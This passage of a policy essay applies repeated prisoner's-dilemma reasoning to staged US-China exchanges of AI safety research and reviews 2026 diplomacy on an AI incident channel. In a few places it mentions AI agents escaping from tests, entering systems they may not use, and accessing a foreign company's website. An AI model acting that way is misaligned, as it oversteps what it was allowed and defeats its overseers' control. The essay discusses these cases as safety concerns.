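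The government could avoid most of these difficulties by sharing methods that no company needs to keep secret, since it would not have to buy a company's method or ask a company to give up its lead. It could share tests from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or point Chinese developers to tests that companies have already released. It could also pay American universities to work on safety problems and publish the results.

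## Reciprocal and staged exchange

Sharing a safety test is one-sided if China offers nothing in return, even when no company objects to giving the test away. Two governments that expect to deal with each other again can do better by making each new contribution depend on what the other has contributed so far. A rival may still try to take more than it gives, but staging the exchange limits how much it can take at any one time.

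### Dealing with the same rival again

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the standard case for reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists for computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. In each round, two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Tit for tat, the simplest program entered, won the first tournament and a larger second one. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

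Here, a government cooperates by sharing the agreed research and defects by accepting the other side's research while withholding its own. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one. That weight is below 1 because governments are impatient and relations may break down. Suppose each government stops sharing for good once the other has cheated. At a weight of 0.5, a government that always shares can expect 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total. One that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is also worth 6 after weighting. At any higher weight, sharing is better. Tit for tat resumes sharing after the other side does, so it needs a weight of at least two-thirds to deter a player from alternating between cheating and sharing.

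Concern for relative gains makes cheating more tempting. In Grieco's formula, a lone cheat's payoff rises from 5 to 5 + 5k, because it comes out 5 ahead. The payoffs for mutual sharing and mutual refusal don't change, since neither leaves a gap. The weight needed for cooperation becomes

(2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k)

which is 0.6 when k is 0.2 and about 0.78 when k is 1. The threshold never quite reaches 1, so two governments that cared enough about the future would share at any k.

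A purely defensive state, which places no value on pulling ahead, is no more tempted to cheat than an egoist, so its threshold stays at 0.5. But its payoff from being cheated falls from 0 to −5k, which makes it more wary of sharing first. Suppose a state gives the next round a weight of 0.8 and thinks its partner will either share until cheated or never share. An egoist would share first if it saw at least a 1 in 7 chance that the partner would share until cheated. A defensive state with a k of 1 would need at least a 1 in 2 chance.

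More frequent rounds make cheating less attractive. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.4 gives the next quarter a weight of about 0.8. With a k of 1, it would cheat in a yearly exchange but not in a quarterly one. The benefit disappears if cheating takes a long time to detect. If a government can cheat for two rounds before the other notices, the threshold at a k of 1 rises from 0.78 to 0.88.

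The United States would notice at once if China failed to hand over a promised test, but it might need years to find out that the Chinese military was using an American reliability method in a way China had ruled out, if it ever did. Reciprocity is therefore much better at enforcing delivery than limits on use, so it does little to ease the fear that a rival will convert what it receives into military power.

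Cheating also becomes more attractive when both sides can foresee the end of an exchange. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Neither government could count on an exchange that depended on the two men after that date, whereas one run by technical agencies might continue.

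### Why small steps help

Staged exchange means sharing in small matched steps, each conditional on the other side having done its part. If the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 describe one complete exchange of research, a government that cheats gets 5 instead of 3, so it will cooperate only if its later dealings with the other are worth at least 2. If the exchange is instead divided into ten equal parts that follow one another quickly, cheating on the last part gains only 0.2, and cheating earlier also forfeits the parts still to come. Later dealings then need to be worth only 0.2. For a government with a k of 1, which also values being ahead, dividing the exchange lowers the required value of later dealings from 7 to 0.7.

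Small steps also make it safer to find out whether the other government will cooperate. The defensive state that needed an even chance of a cooperative partner would need only a 1 in 14 chance if the first round were a tenth of the normal size. But a patient cheat could behave well in the small round and wait for a large one. A clean record on trivial items is therefore poor evidence about valuable ones, and steps should grow slowly.

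Some research is hard to share in stages. The central idea of constitutional AI fits in a sentence, and that sentence gives a recipient most of what it needs to start work. Tests are easier to share in stages because a laboratory can hand over the questions on one subject and keep the rest.

### Moving first

Tit for tat requires someone to make the first offer. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile powers to begin, which he called graduated reciprocation. One side announces a series of small conciliatory acts, explains their purpose, and carries them out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything. It invites a response in kind and takes larger steps if it gets one. It keeps the ability to defend itself throughout, and if the other side exploits a concession, it retaliates only enough to restore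 the earlier position.

People often cite President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 as an example of reciprocity. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Ten days later Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The speech may have helped bring about these agreements, but the two governments were already negotiating on both, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them only eight months earlier. The United States had also finished a long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so it gave up little by pausing.

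Washington could announce that it would publish a set of lessons each quarter on isolating AI models during dangerous tests, and invite Beijing to do the same. These lessons would probably not improve a rival's capabilities much, so Washington would lose little if Beijing did not reciprocate.

The harder problem is getting Beijing to recognize the publication as a concession. American laboratories routinely publish safety papers for their own reasons. Chinese companies give away the weights of their best models, and Hugging Face used one to investigate OpenAI's breach. Officials in Beijing could reasonably claim that China had already made the first move and was waiting for an answer. Osgood insisted on announcing each act and its purpose in advance to prevent this sort of confusion.

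### Evening out the gains

The payoffs so far assume that both sides gain equally when both share. Suppose instead that the United States gets 3 and China gets 4, with k at 1 for both and everything else unchanged. To keep sharing, the United States must then give the next round a weight of at least 0.89, and China at least 0.56. If k were 2, the United States would refuse to share no matter how much it valued the future, because sharing would be worth no more to it than not sharing.

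A side payment can fix this. If China hands over something worth ½ in every round when both share, each side gets 3.5 and each needs a weight of 0.72. The payment makes the United States less tempted to cheat and China more tempted, which helps the exchange last provided China was less tempted to begin with. The payment should come in instalments, because the United States could take a single large payment at the start and then stop sharing.

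Governments can also even out gains by exchanging different things. Suppose sharing an American testing method is worth 3 to China and 1 to the United States, which benefits from safer Chinese models. If Washington gives the method away, China gains 2 more than the United States does, so Washington refuses if k exceeds ½. Now suppose China offers in return unpublished records of its incident reporting, which are worth 2 to the United States and which China loses nothing by sharing. Both sides then gain 3, so Washington accepts at any k.

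Such records might be very useful now because, as Triolo told VOA, Washington would need its own domestic reporting system before an alert channel could work.

### A three-stage example

The exchange below is hypothetical. It uses items that would give a rival little extra capability, and it puts the least sensitive first.

| Stage | The United States provides | China provides | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
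| 1. Incidents | An account, with the company's consent, of how agents escaped from a test | An account of a similar failure and how the company reported it | Technical staff question each other and compare the answers with public evidence |
| 2. Tests | A test of whether an agent stays within the systems it may use | A test its regulators use, and a list of those they dropped | Both sides run both tests on the same open-weight models and compare scores |
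| 3. Safeguards | A method for filtering biological hazards out of training data | Results from filtering Chinese-language data | Outside testers look for the missing knowledge in new open-weight models from both countries |

The two governments would deliver each pair of items on the same day, perhaps through a third country. No stage would begin until both items from the previous stage had passed the check. If an item was more than 60 days late or failed twice, the exchange would stop and both sides would keep what they had. Either side could restart it by supplying the missing item, so a misunderstanding wouldn't end the arrangement for good.

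The checks differ in strength. In the first stage, a government could supply an accurate but trivial account, and the other side would have trouble proving that the government had something better. The second check is the strongest, because anyone can rerun a test on a model that both sides have downloaded, and neither side has to expose a closed model. The third would take months, because someone has to build and release a model first.

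Suppose the items in the three stages are worth 1, 2 and 4 to whoever receives them, and the giver loses a quarter of that value by sharing each one. Cheating in the first stage saves an egoist 0.25 but forfeits 4.5 from later stages, so it isn't worthwhile. Cheating in the last stage saves 1 and forfeits nothing. For a government with a k of 1, cheating in the last stage is worth 6, and cheating in the second gains as much as it forfeits. The stakes therefore rise too quickly for rivals who care much about rank. Dividing the last item into four parts would cut the gain from cheating at the end from 6 to 1.5, and planning a fourth stage before the third was over would give both sides more to lose by cheating in the third.

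All this assumes that the two governments agree on what the items are worth. In the exchange of a testing method for incident records, American officials might value the records at 1 instead of 2. They would then see the United States gaining 2 and China 3, and refuse if k exceeded 2. Chinese officials might think the testing method was worth only 2 to them and the records worth 3 to the Americans. They would then see China gaining 2 and the United States 4, and refuse if k exceeded 1. Each government would believe that the other gained more from the deal, and both could be sincere.

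Trade negotiators avoid much of this difficulty because goods have prices. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the new Board of Trade is to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for better tariff treatment. Nobody can price a test of agent behaviour this way. Exchanging items of the same kind, such as one incident account for another, makes comparison easier but loses most of the advantage of trading things the other side lacks.

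A government may also want to leave because an honest exchange has helped the other side's capabilities more than it expected. An exit clause that required no proof of cheating would reassure it, and Grieco would expect this to make it more willing to join. But if either side can leave at any time, both have less reason to expect the exchange to last, so the threat of ending it does less to deter cheating.

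### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not begun anything like this exchange. They agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. On 20 September, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only that the two had discussed AI-related issues (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not accepted it at the time of reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue.

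Five days later the White House announced that the two sides would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue was to meet again by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kyle Chan told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Sisson thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

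Bessent described the American aims in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and the Treasury released the text. Newsroom America reported that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He presented the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and misunderstanding. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

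A week later, neither government had told the public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge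 of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Reciprocity could do little to enforce such a promise, because neither side can see whether a person approved the other's decision. The promise may hold anyway, since commanders have their own reasons for wanting control over their weapons. It also requires neither side to share research or give up its position, which may explain why the two presidents could agree on it while competing in other areas.

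As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue or a working channel, but other contacts continued. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, where they discussed crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they discussed unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026). Their work on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

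Washington has also started to develop practices that it might one day offer in an exchange. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December signatories of the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Neither step would enable the government to warn Beijing of an incident in time unless companies also agreed to report incidents.

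McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Chinese observers have noticed how limited the American offer is. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could build safeguards together, but also that the winner in AI would simply win. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan reads this as an attempt to manage risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. Bessent would probably accept that description. If Beijing sees the dialogue as a way to preserve an American lead, it has less reason to contribute anything valuable.

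### Why Sheehan would keep chips out

China would probably most like to receive chips in return for safety cooperation. Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want only to trade more work on safety for looser export controls. He argues that safety is a complex, changing problem, and that a government working on it as a half-hearted concession won't make real progress. Side payments can get a government to provide a document or complete a test, but they can't easily get it to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

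The second reason against adding chips follows from the relative-gains objection itself. If China gains more from American safety research, China should compensate the United States. Adding chips would instead compensate the side that already gains more, in the form most easily turned into stronger models. American compensation makes more sense for a safeguard that mainly protects Americans and whose burden on China exceeds its benefit to China. Suppose China loses 4 by adopting the safeguard, and each country receives a benefit of 3. The United States could then give China something worth 2 that is harder than chips to turn into stronger models, leaving each country with a net gain of 1.

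Leaving chip export controls out of a safety arrangement also has a drawback, because a threat to tighten them would give Beijing much more to lose by cheating than a threat to end technical talks. But linking the two would expose the talks to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the summit went ahead with AI safety on the agenda. Had the governments tied safety to chips, Beijing might have treated the new rule as a breach of the safety arrangement.

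Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would talk to get better at doing so. Governments would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and experts could handle the rest in unofficial meetings. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are unlikely for now and would treat one as a bonus.

Sheehan's approach avoids most of the difficulties of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because neither side's safety work depends on the other's and there is no defection to punish. It suits methods that protect the country using them, but does less for safeguards that mainly protect foreigners, which a self-interested government has too little reason to adopt. Matched steps or a side payment could help in those cases. Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology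 develops.

### Common terms without common technology

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the United States and China agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing technology. An American who accepts the relative-gains objection could agree to most of this. A common definition of a serious incident would not improve either country's models, and both governments would get it at the same time, so it would create almost no gains that could be split unequally or turned into a strategic advantage.

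Shared terms would also make reciprocity work better. Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese company's website and does no damage. If Washington considers this too minor to report through the alert channel and Beijing disagrees, Beijing will think Washington has broken its promise. Tit for tat handles such errors badly, because each side keeps punishing the other for the last punishment. An agreed threshold, such as any unauthorized access to a system in the other country, would prevent some of these disputes.

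Definitions alone don't make a model safer, though, and negotiating them could give away information. A government that insisted on excluding a certain kind of failure might lead its rival to suspect that it had experienced one. Each side may also push for terms that favor its own developers, as with any common standard.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib would answer the objection by eliminating the gap between the two countries. They reject disarmament because AI, unlike missiles, brings large civilian benefits that neither country would give up. A model is software, so the leading country could give its rival a copy at no cost, leaving neither ahead. But neither could be sure that the other was handing over its best model. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments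 put their AI investment into making it the best in the world. The merged laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run AI roughly equally.

They argue that this would benefit even the leader, because a country that expected to lose the race permanently might attack before it was over, and two governments racing each other would be tempted to spend less on keeping AI under control. This resembles Powell's reasoning, since the leader gives up an advantage to remove a threat of force. The argument is more persuasive to someone who believes that winning would bring unassailable military dominance than to someone who expects a lead of a few months to bring better products.

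An American official who starts from today's positions would see the laboratory as the largest relative gain China could be offered. If the 16 to 1 ratio in AI computing power applies to running models, dividing the combined 17 units equally would leave each country with 8.5. The United States would lose nearly half its computing power, and China's would grow more than eightfold. Goldstein and Salib say their plan would preserve the balance of power, but that is true only if the two countries are already level.

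The joint laboratory would also leave room for cheating, because either government could take its ideas home, improve them in secret, and have a better model than the shared one. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory having more talent and computing power than any secret rival. Its staff would probably have to trust each other more than American and Chinese weapons scientists did after years of visits. Both governments would also have to commit their best people and most of their money near the start, so neither could first test the other's good faith with a smaller commitment. A laboratory limited to testing open-weight models would require much less commitment, and either government could leave it without losing anything it needed.
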